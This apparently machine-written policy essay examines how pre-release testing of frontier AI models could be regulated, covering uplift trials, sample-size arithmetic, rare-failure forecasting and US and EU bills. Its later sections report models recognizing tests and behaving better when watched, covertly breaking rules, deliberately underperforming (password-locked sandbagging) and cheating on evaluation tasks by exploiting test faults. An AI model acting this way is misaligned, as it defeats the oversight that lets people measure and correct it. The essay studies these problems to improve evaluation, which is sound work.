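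A better investment memo is only a surrogate endpoint, like a smaller tumour in a cancer trial. The benefit comes when the client makes a better decision or the employee gets home earlier, and the benchmark measures neither. In February 2026, AISI published a pilot study with the British government's Future of Work Unit of how much AI raises workers' productivity on common tasks. A regulator could use larger studies of this kind.

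The same measurement can often count as uplift or benefit, depending on the user. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants with AI successfully grew cells about six days sooner. That would be a benefit if the user were a new technician at a vaccine company and a risk if the user were planning an attack. The trial can measure the time saved, but the regulator would have to estimate how many users of each kind there will be.

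Safeguards usually reduce both harmful and legitimate uses of a model. According to Infobae, OpenAI concedes that its tighter restrictions make GPT-6.2 less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. A regulator that measured only refusals would count this as an improvement and overlook defenders who could no longer get help fixing security flaws.

### How companies turn scores into decisions

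OpenAI's own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets two levels for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them while OpenAI is still developing it and using it internally. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

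No single score puts a model in either category. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that, based on its own tests and expert opinion, it "cannot rule out" Critical abilities in Astra (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*). OpenAI reports that, when it investigated further, Astra broke out of a browser's protections and combined several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system. The company then concluded that the model was Critical. In a later test against recent browser flaws, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 31.5% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra in 53.5%. Both count as Critical, so the category doesn't reflect this difference.

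OpenAI can still release a model rated Critical. It released both versions of Astra after adding safeguards. For the first, it encrypted copies of the model, limited who could access them, and monitored all work in which the model used tools.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can give people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons. It crosses CB-2 if it can give more expert groups significant help in making new weapons that could do far more damage. As with OpenAI's levels, a model that crosses either threshold needs stronger protection. Whether the help is "significant" is largely a matter of the company's judgement, and a result like Hong and colleagues' 1.4-fold estimate could support either answer.

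Copying these thresholds into a statute would cause problems because they are vague. A company can use a vague threshold because it both writes the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it, and it can rewrite the threshold if a rival gets ahead. A regulator has to tell developers what evidence it wants and defend each refusal in court, as the FDA has had to do over sweet-flavoured e-cigarettes. But a developer couldn't raise a legal threshold the week before a launch.

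Company thresholds do have the advantage of speed. Within days of seeing new test results, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical abilities, while an agency might need months to change a formal rule. Congress could get some of that speed by defining the danger in general terms in the statute and letting officials update the tests.

### Designing a legal uplift test

Suppose a legislature wants a numerical threshold for biological uplift. The regulator might write the following rule, whose figures are invented.

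| Choice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Participants | Adults with at most two weeks of laboratory experience, after a security check |
| Comparison group | Similar people with the internet and the best AI model that anyone can already download |
| Endpoint | Completing three harmless laboratory tasks within eight weeks |
| Threshold | The new model raises the completion rate from 5% to 10% |
| Sample size | Enough people for an 80% chance of detecting that increase |

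Every row would be controversial. The comparison group matters most, because the test measures how much the model improves on the tools that group has. Hong and colleagues compared AI with no AI, which would be an odd comparison in 2027. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework used the tools available in 2021 as its baseline for biological help, so the baseline stays fixed however much other models improve. If the baseline were the newest downloadable model, small increases could add up unnoticed, as the changes to metal hip implants did.

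The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 people per group. Hong and colleagues had 76 and 77. A trial of that size would have only about a one in five chance of detecting this increase.

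The required number changes greatly with the size of the effect.

| What the trial must detect or rule out | People per group |
|---|---|
| An increase from 5% to 20% | About 70 |
| An increase from 5% to 10% | About 430 |
| An increase from 5% to 7% | About 2,200 |
| No increase as large as 5 percentage points, if the true rates are both 5% | About 300 |
| No increase as large as 2 percentage points, if the true rates are both 5% | About 1,900 |

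The last two rows apply if the developer has the burden of proof and must show that its model adds little. In the existing trial, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about ten percentage points fewer successes with AI to seven points more. With that result, the government could not prove an increase of five points and the developer could not rule one out, so the model would go on sale only if the government had the burden of proof.

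Money wouldn't be the main obstacle. Two groups of 430 people would spend about 134,000 hours in the laboratory if they attended every session that Hong and colleagues ran. Paying them $30 an hour would cost about $4 million, which a frontier developer could easily afford.

Time is much harder to find. The Cambridge laboratory trained 153 people in eight weeks, so it would need six back-to-back rounds, or about 11 months. Six laboratories working in parallel could finish in eight weeks, plus the time for recruiting people and checking results. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days later. The gap could have been shorter, since Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company held back a version in between over concerns about how well it stayed within its authorization.

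Two new models came out during Hong and colleagues' trial, on days 28 and 35, and participants in the AI group could use them, so the result describes a changing mixture of models. A trial required by law would probably have to use one model throughout, and the developer might be preparing a replacement by the time officials had the result.

The endpoint would also have to be set in advance. After their trial ended, but before they knew who was in which group, Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus that counted as success. They had a practical reason and disclosed the change. In a legally required test of a product worth billions of dollars, the losing side would probably challenge such a change in court.

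A regulator could save time by choosing an easier endpoint. Detecting the difference the trial found in growing cells, 55.3% against 68.8%, would take about 200 people per group. But growing cells is only a first step, and a model that helps people do it may not help them produce a weapon.

A better plan might be to run one large trial a year and use it to check cheaper tests. If written questions and short laboratory exercises predicted which models helped novices in the trial, officials could use those tests on each new release. If they didn't, officials would know to stop relying on them. The trials would give hundreds of people practice at skills with dangerous uses, so the security check in the first row would be essential.

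### What these tests leave out

All these tests measure things a tester can provoke or observe within hours or weeks, so they miss harms that develop more slowly. OpenAI tests whether its model responds well to teenagers who show signs of emotional reliance on it, but the score measures the responses, not how the teenagers are doing six months later. The company also warns that these tests concentrate on difficult cases, so their scores don't show how often problems occur in ordinary use.

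Effects on employment depend on much more than a model's abilities. A test can show that a model prepares accounts well, but whether accountants lose their jobs depends on what the model costs, how many firms adopt it and whether cheaper accounts bring in more customers. In November OpenAI made its best model 20% cheaper for developers than the version it had released in September. No safety test would record that change, which could affect jobs more than a few extra points on a benchmark.

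A model's effect on public opinion may matter even if it is too small to find in a trial. Suppose the way a model describes a political issue moves support from 50% to 50.5% among the people who use it. Half a percentage point is enough to decide a close referendum, but by the formula above, a trial would need about 157,000 people per group to detect it reliably. Few regulators could run such a trial before every release.

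Testing one model at a time also misses what happens when many systems interact, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. A regulator could usefully test a thousand copies of a model together before approving it, but after release the model would also interact with models from other developers, including some that didn't exist at the time of the test. If most banks used the same model to detect fraud, a criminal who found one trick it missed could use that trick against all of them. A test at a single bank would show that the model missed the trick, but not how many other banks were exposed to it.

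## Whether a test can show that a model is not harmful

One missed fraud shows that a bank's model has a weakness. Showing that it has none is much harder, because testers who find no weakness may have stopped too early. Statisticians can calculate how much a clean result rules out, which is less than most people expect.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and each use is independent of the others. The chance of *n* harmless answers in a row is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Testers who have seen *n* harmless answers want to know the highest failure rate that could plausibly have produced them. By convention, they look for the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

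(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This gives the rule of three, which says that after *n* trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

This calculation gives the one-in-1,000 limit mentioned earlier for a 3,000-patient drug trial. For a chatbot that completes 10,000 test conversations without a harmful answer, the limit is 300 failures per million conversations.

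| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in 100 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 per million | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 300 per million | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 per million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 per 100 million | 1 |

Ruling out a failure rate of one in 100 million takes about 300 million trials without a failure. If one failure occurred, the testers would need about 474 million trials in total to make the same claim.

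No drug company could enrol 300 million patients, but a developer could run 300 million short conversations, which would cost $3 million at one cent each. Marking them would be harder than running them. If an automatic marker raised a false alarm once in 10,000 conversations, people would have 30,000 false alarms to check. If it also missed half of the real failures, the developer would need twice as many conversations to detect the same number.

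### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines this problem for flight software that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Software that just meets this standard would run for an average of ten billion hours between failures. One test computer would need about 1.14 million years, on average, to produce a single failure, and 10,000 computers running at once would need 114 years.

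Removing bugs doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend had continued, the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation requirement, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that an observer with no other information should give a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing an even chance of running for another 1,000. In general, the chance of surviving *t* more hours after *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failure is *t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*), so the same program has only about a 1% chance of lasting another 100,000 hours. Anyone more confident than that must have another reason, such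 as a good understanding of the design.

A company's record is also weak evidence that its next model will be safe. By a similar formula, a developer that has released ten models without a disaster has an 11 in 12 chance of avoiding one with the next. The formula assumes total ignorance about everything except the record, so the remaining one in 12 shouldn't be taken literally. But it also assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, and developers release frontier models because these can do things earlier models couldn't.

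Repairing a fault raises the same difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a worse fault, and that the only way to be confident it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time. A developer that retrains a model after a failed test faces this problem, because retraining can change the model's behaviour on requests unrelated to the failure.

For cars, the standard calculation comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. It starts from the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Cars about as safe as human drivers would sometimes kill someone, though, and estimating their death rate to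 within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test drives alone can't show whether the cars are safe before they are sold, and they recommend rules that change as evidence comes in.

### Why a chatbot is harder to test than a car

All these calculations assume that the test is a fair sample of real use. A car company can come close to this by driving on the roads its customers use. A chatbot's testers have to guess what millions of people will type, including requests for jobs that nobody has thought of yet. Suppose the testers left out a kind of request that makes up one in 10,000 in real use, and the model gives a harmful answer to one in 100 of those. It would then fail once per million requests in real use, but the testers could run a billion conversations without seeing that failure.

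Some users also look for failures on purpose. If a safeguard fails once in 10,000 attempts, an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, since 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 0.63. After 30,000 attempts the chance is 95%. By the rule of three, testers would also need about 30,000 attempts without a failure to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

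Real attackers do better than this because they learn from each refusal. If one of them publishes a method that works reliably, the safeguard may fail almost every time for anyone who copies it. So the model's failure rate under attack depends partly on what attackers know, and it can rise suddenly even if the model hasn't changed.

### Forecasting rare failures

Testers can learn more from a small test if they estimate how likely each question is to produce a harmful answer, instead of recording only whether it did. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this, for example by asking each question many times. A question that gets a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts would usually count as a pass, but this method records the 1-in-1,000 probability. The highest of these probabilities rose in a regular way as the number of questions grew, so testers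 can extend the trend to a much larger number of questions.

In an invented example, testers ask a model 1,000 questions. The riskiest 1% each have at least a one in 10<sup>6</sup> chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a one in 10<sup>4</sup> chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern holds, it falls by another third each time the number of questions grows tenfold. The testers should then expect the riskiest of 10,000 questions to have about a one in 460 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 100,000 to have about a one in 60 chance. This forecast would be a clear warning even if the model gave no harmful answers during the test.

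Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the results of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all their settings, forecasts for the riskiest question were that close 72% of the time and were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method's forecasts were too low 72% of the time. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they give developers false confidence.

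The method deals with scale better than with the other two problems, because it assumes that later questions resemble the test questions and that attackers don't adapt. The largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many questions as the test, while popular models handle billions of requests. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue that far but couldn't afford to check. A tenfold margin of error is also wide for a legal limit. Even so, a testing law could require developers to report these probabilities, because a count of passes and failures discards useful evidence.

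### When testers don't get the model's best

The arithmetic is valid only if every result reflects what the model can do, but a model may fail a task only because the testers used poor prompts or tools. Running more trials doesn't fix this, because even ten thousand failures with a bad prompt are very little evidence of how the model would do with a good one.

In 2024 Greenblatt, Roger, Krasheninnikov and Krueger measured how well testers can recover a hidden ability. They trained models to do badly at certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to restore the ability without the password. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough. This is encouraging for testers who are allowed to retrain the model, but many outside testers can only send it prompts.

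Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, suggest giving testers more access than the public will have, including access to versions without safety training. If skilled testers with those advantages can't get dangerous help from a model, an ordinary criminal using the public version probably can't either. This argument doesn't cover a model that might act on its own. For such a model, testers need to find the true limit of its abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to show they have reached it, partly because the model might do badly on purpose.

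### When the model recognizes the test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported in 2025 that signs of this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. Researchers can usually count only cases where a model mentions the test in its written reasoning, so the true rate may be higher.

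In another 2025 study, the two organizations trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules secretly, and the rate at which it did so in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. They also found evidence that models misbehaved less when they identified a situation as a test, so some of the improvement may have come from better recognition of tests.

How much this weakens a test depends on how often the model recognizes that it is being tested. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognizes a test, and it passes 10,000 test conversations. If it recognized 20.6% of them, the other 7,940 still count as evidence, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises only from 300 to about 380 per million. If it recognized 99%, only 100 conversations count, and the failure rate could be as high as 3%, even though the test report would look the same.

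Carmakers have exploited the same weakness in product tests. In September 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had put the software in about 11 million cars worldwide, and American models had been passing the test since 2009. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust while they drove, and repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed it. Smoking machines gave misleading results because people smoked differently from the machines, whereas Volkswagen's cars changed their own behaviour during the test.

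A week after the accusation, the agency told carmakers that it might test any car under conditions it hadn't announced. American law already banned "defeat devices", and Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017. A similar ban would cover an AI developer that deliberately trained a model to recognize tests. It would be less effective if the model learned to do so during ordinary training, because investigators might find no evidence that anyone had ordered or intended it. A law could instead require developers to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in actual use, as the West Virginia researchers did with the cars.

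### When the model cheats

METR (2026) estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. The estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

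| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure puts Sol behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos, while the highest would put it far ahead. METR also has few long tasks, with only five of its 228 taking people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

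When a model cheats on a test, no scoring rule is obviously right. If cheating counts as failure, a model that could have solved the task honestly looks weaker than it is, and a developer that wants a low score for dangerous abilities benefits from the cheating. If cheating counts as success, the score includes tasks the model didn't actually do. The choice is even less clear in a hacking test, because finding faults in a computer system is part of the skill testers want to measure.

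METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgement may well be right, but it came mostly from evidence outside the test, some of which the developer supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's report. METR says this review was about confidential information and didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

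METR found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI had caught and reported it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that telling an honest model from one that hides its misbehaviour requires deep access to the company's internal systems, which testers don't normally get before a release.

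### Evidence instead of proof

Supporters of mandatory testing can accept all this and reply that nobody proves drugs harmless either, as Vioxx showed. The FDA can accept the remaining risk partly because injuries happen to one patient at a time, so it has a chance to act before most of the harm is done.

This approach works for everyday harms from AI but not for catastrophes. Suppose people use a model 100 million times a day and it fails once in 100 million uses. If each failure injures one person, about 365 people a year are hurt, which might be acceptable for such a widely used product. The same rate is intolerable if each failure starts an epidemic, and even 300 million trials without a failure would be far too few to rule out such a catastrophe.

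Another reply is that the law should require evidence of safety rather than proof. Taken literally, a duty to prove a model safe would ban every model, because nobody knows what such a proof would look like. Officials would probably avoid a total ban by accepting a substitute, which might be an enormous dossier that only the largest companies could afford to write, or a narrow guarantee, such as one that the model never uses a racial slur. If the law required evidence instead, a developer could honestly report how hard its testers looked for harms and what they found.

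Lawyers already use "burden of proof" in roughly this sense, so the reply corrects a misunderstanding more than it changes the policy. It also doesn't settle how much evidence is enough. If a statute requires "adequate evidence of safety" without specifying a failure rate or a margin, the regulator has to decide, and then the courts.

### When a model is too weak to do harm

Testers can best answer the statistical problem by showing that a model clearly isn't capable enough to do the damage, which doesn't take millions of trials. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an older OpenAI model, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. It judged the model unlikely to automate AI research or to copy itself and survive outside human control. Both would require far longer projects, so the conclusion could hold even if the estimate were fairly far off.

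The argument depends on a wide gap, and the gap has been narrowing. Even the lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is about four times as long as the one for the older model. A 50% success rate is also the wrong threshold for a crime that someone can attempt repeatedly, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

Barnett and Thiergart add that the test task must be one the model has to master before it can do the dangerous one. Otherwise a model could fail the test and still be dangerous, just as someone who can't pick a lock might still get into a house through an open window. They think experts can rule out such alternatives when the danger is human misuse, provided the experts understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. This is harder for a model acting by itself, because it may succeed in ways no human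 would try.

### Looking inside, secret tests and staged release

Testers can also study what happens inside a model. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent awareness of being tested, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This kind of method can reveal that a good score depended partly on the model recognizing the test, which adding more questions would not show. But Carpenter and Ezell note that researchers developed many of these methods on small models, and that how much they reveal about large ones remains an open question. Regulators cannot yet establish that a model is safe by examining its internals.

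Keeping a test secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. But the model may still recognize artificial questions, and a test that runs on the developer's own computers may not stay secret for long. Requests that real customers sent to an earlier model are harder to recognize as a test. They also represent ordinary use better, though they leave out requests that people will make only once the new model can handle them.

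Under staged release, a developer offers the model to a small group first and to more people only if nothing goes wrong, much as self-driving car companies started in a few cities. Each stage also tests the model. After a million conversations without a failure, the failure rate is probably below three per million, so a second stage of ten million conversations should produce at most about 30 failures. The developer can stop there if it sees any. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no other information would put the chance of a second stage without failures at only one in 11, so the developer should expect to see some.

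Staged release works best when people notice failures quickly and the developer can undo the release. It is no use for a model whose weights anyone can download, and it offers little protection against a single catastrophic failure. Early users also tend to be the wrong sample for studying misuse, because developers usually begin with trusted partners and determined criminals may not get access until the last stage.

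These methods are worth combining because each covers something the others miss, but Littlewood and Strigini warn against expecting too much from the combination. They calculated that, for software, a good development record and a long test without failures together justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

### Stating the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart would require developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests and let outside experts review them. For an existing model, the developer would have to explain why it thinks its testers considered every important route to harm, chose tasks that the model must master before it can do damage, and came close enough to the model's best performance. They think a developer might be able to justify all three claims for human misuse, but they don't see how it could for a model acting on its own.

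Developers also use today's tests to decide whether it is safe to train the next model. This requires the further assumption that warning signs will appear long enough before the dangerous ability for someone to stop the training. Barnett and Thiergart know of no method for predicting how long before the ability the signs will appear, or whether they will appear before it at all.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would halt development if a developer couldn't justify its assumptions. They believe that nobody can currently justify several of these assumptions, so the rule would stop most frontier development as soon as it took effect. Their position is consistent, and the institute does favour a halt. But requiring developers to publish their assumptions is useful even without a rule that halts development. As with a safety case, a regulator that reads "we assume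 that the model did not recognize the test" knows what to check next.

### Claims that a test can support

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that people rely on a test only as far as its evidence justifies. How much evidence assessors require would depend on the exact claim, how severe an error would be and whether the error could be reversed. The table applies this idea to claims about a frontier model, starting with those that tests support best.

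| Claim | Evidence needed | What could still make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do this dangerous task | One verified success | It cheated, and nobody noticed |
| It fails less than once in 1,000 requests of this kind | About 3,000 clean trials on a fair sample | It recognized the test, or users ask for other things |
| The new version fails no more often than the old one on this test | Thousands of trials of each version | The new version is better at recognizing tests |
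| It can't do this task with any known method | Failure by a wide margin, after skilled testers have retrained it | Someone invents a better method |
| A skilled attacker would need at least 100 hours to defeat the safeguards | Many skilled attackers who all fail within that time | An outsider has an idea that none of them had |
| It behaves well when it thinks nobody is watching | Evidence from its internals and from real use, as well as tests | It hides its misbehaviour from those checks too |
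| It is harmless | No test is enough | Anything the testers didn't think of |

A regulator can write the first four claims into a rule in numerical terms. The claim about attackers needs an expiry date, because attackers improve. If a developer can't support the claim that its model behaves well when unwatched, the regulator can still limit what the model can access and require a person to approve its riskiest actions. The certificate should avoid the word "safe" and name the model version, the kind of requests tested and the date of the test.

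## What laws and bills require before release

No law in the United States or the European Union requires a developer to get any official certificate before releasing a frontier model. The laws in force mostly require companies to assess their own models and disclose the results. Several bills in Congress would go further, but most would let the government stop a dangerous model rather than require permission for every release.

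### Laws already passed

The EU's AI Act requires testing of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", such as a threat to public health across the EU, and it applies to any company that offers models in Europe. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The tests must include attacks on the model, and the developer must also reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof.

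The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Developers don't need its approval to release a model, but companies that follow a voluntary code of practice send it a safety report around the time of release.

American state laws rely on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model, and report serious incidents to the state. The law doesn't prescribe particular tests or require an outside audit, so a company can comply by choosing an easy test and reporting it honestly.

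New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. Illinois had passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, by the time the Future of Privacy Forum published *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). OpenAI describes the three state laws as sharing common requirements, and none of them requires approval before release.

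China comes closer to requiring permission. Since 2023, companies there have had to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering a chatbot to the public, though officials mainly check for forbidden content.

### The June order

President Trump signed the White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered". The test doesn't include biological weapons. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, or may decline to do so. The order states that its section on this process doesn't authorize any compulsory licence or permit.

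The 30 days were a compromise. A draft in May, the month Kevin Hassett asked for models to be "proven safe", had allowed the government 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over concerns about American competitiveness.

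On 3 August the administration announced that it had finished the voluntary framework the order called for, but didn't publish it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft and suggested edits, according to Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*. Five Democratic senators asked which agency decides and how a company can appeal. The test questions may need to stay secret, but there seems to be less reason to keep this information from the public.

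### The proposals side by side

Representative Josh Gottheimer said in June that the "purely voluntary nature" of the White House's AI executive order "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). His American AI Security Act would make NSA review compulsory. In July, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House, which relies on audits and emergency orders.

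In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing by the Department of Energy. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a new agency is running. OpenAI and Anthropic have written their own proposals.

| Law or proposal | Who or what it covers | Who tests, and for what | Who has to prove what | Who can stop a release | If the government is late |
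|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models; testing above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Developer, for systemic risks; the Commission can test too | Commission must establish a breach | Commission, usually afterwards | Release doesn't wait |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue over $500 million | Developer, for catastrophic risks | State must prove a breach | Nobody | Release doesn't wait |
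| June order | Models above an NSA hacking threshold | NSA, for hacking | Neither side | Nobody | Release doesn't wait |
| American AI Security Act | Models that the Commerce Department defines | NSA, for hacking and for chemical, biological and radiological weapons | Developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations | NSA, in effect | Developer may release |
| FRONTIER Act | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; more duties for bigger companies | Developer and private assessors, for catastrophic risks | Commerce must justify its order | Secretary of Commerce | Order lapses |
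| Hawley-Blumenthal | Models above a computing threshold | Energy Department, for loss of control, use as a weapon and other harms | Developer must take part | Energy Department, if the developer doesn't take part | No automatic permission |
| Senate draft | The most advanced models | In dispute | Undecided | Government, subject to a court challenge | Undecided |
| Sanders-Casar | Advanced AI | A new agency, for dangerous capabilities | Developers must wait for its rules | The new agency | The pause continues |
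| OpenAI's June blueprint | Frontier models | The Commerce Department's CAISI, for severe risks | Developer must explain the remaining risks | Nobody | Developer may release |
| Anthropic's draft | The largest developers | Developer and outside evaluators, for serious risks | Commerce must persuade a judge | A federal judge | Release doesn't wait |

Most of these proposals resemble car regulation more than drug regulation, because under them the government would need a reason to take a model off the market.

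### When the deadline passes

The American AI Security Act is the closest to drug approval. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after a substantial modification, along with information about training, safety tests and release plans. According to MeriTalk, they would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model. But developers could go ahead if the review is late, so the Act's strength depends on how many reviewers the agency has.

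Suppose five developers each release one new or substantially modified model a month. If every review takes 30 days, the NSA would need enough staff to review about five models at once. With staff for only three, it could finish about 36 of the year's 60 reviews, and the other 24 models could be released without review. The optional 30-day extension wouldn't help, because a team that spends longer on one model starts the next one later.

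OpenAI's blueprint would require evaluation by CAISI before release, but Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that CAISI couldn't block a model even if it finished the evaluation on time. The blueprint also doesn't define "severe risk".

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would allow developers to deploy a model only if they comply, and would fine violators daily, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would comply by taking part in the programme and handing over what the Energy Department requests, so a developer whose model did badly could still release it. The department would know the result and use what it learned to plan permanent rules.

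In their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose to pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has clear rules and a process for reviewing models, so delays by officials would keep models off the market. They would also permanently ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for offenders. The summary's definition includes systems that match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which could arguably cover some models already on sale.

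Sanders has also tried to make pre-release approval mandatory indirectly. In March he published a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centers. According to Gizmodo, the moratorium would last until Congress met several conditions, including passing a law that requires the government to review and approve AI systems before release.

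### The emergency order

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could release a model on the same day it published a report about it. The Secretary of Commerce could then suspend the model, or its development or internal use, if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve help with a weapon, certain crimes the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model evading control. The Secretary couldn't use this power if a model helped criminals steal $30,000 from each of 50,000 people in separate frauds, even though the victims would lose $1.5 billion in total.

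The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, and without warning if the danger was urgent enough. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the department would have another 30 days to decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show "adequate evidence" for the order. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and a final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding.

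No court could review the provisional order until there was a final one, except on constitutional grounds, so a company might lose 45 days of sales before a judge looked at the case. That is a long time for a product that may soon be replaced, as GPT-6 Astra was when OpenAI replaced it after 75 days.

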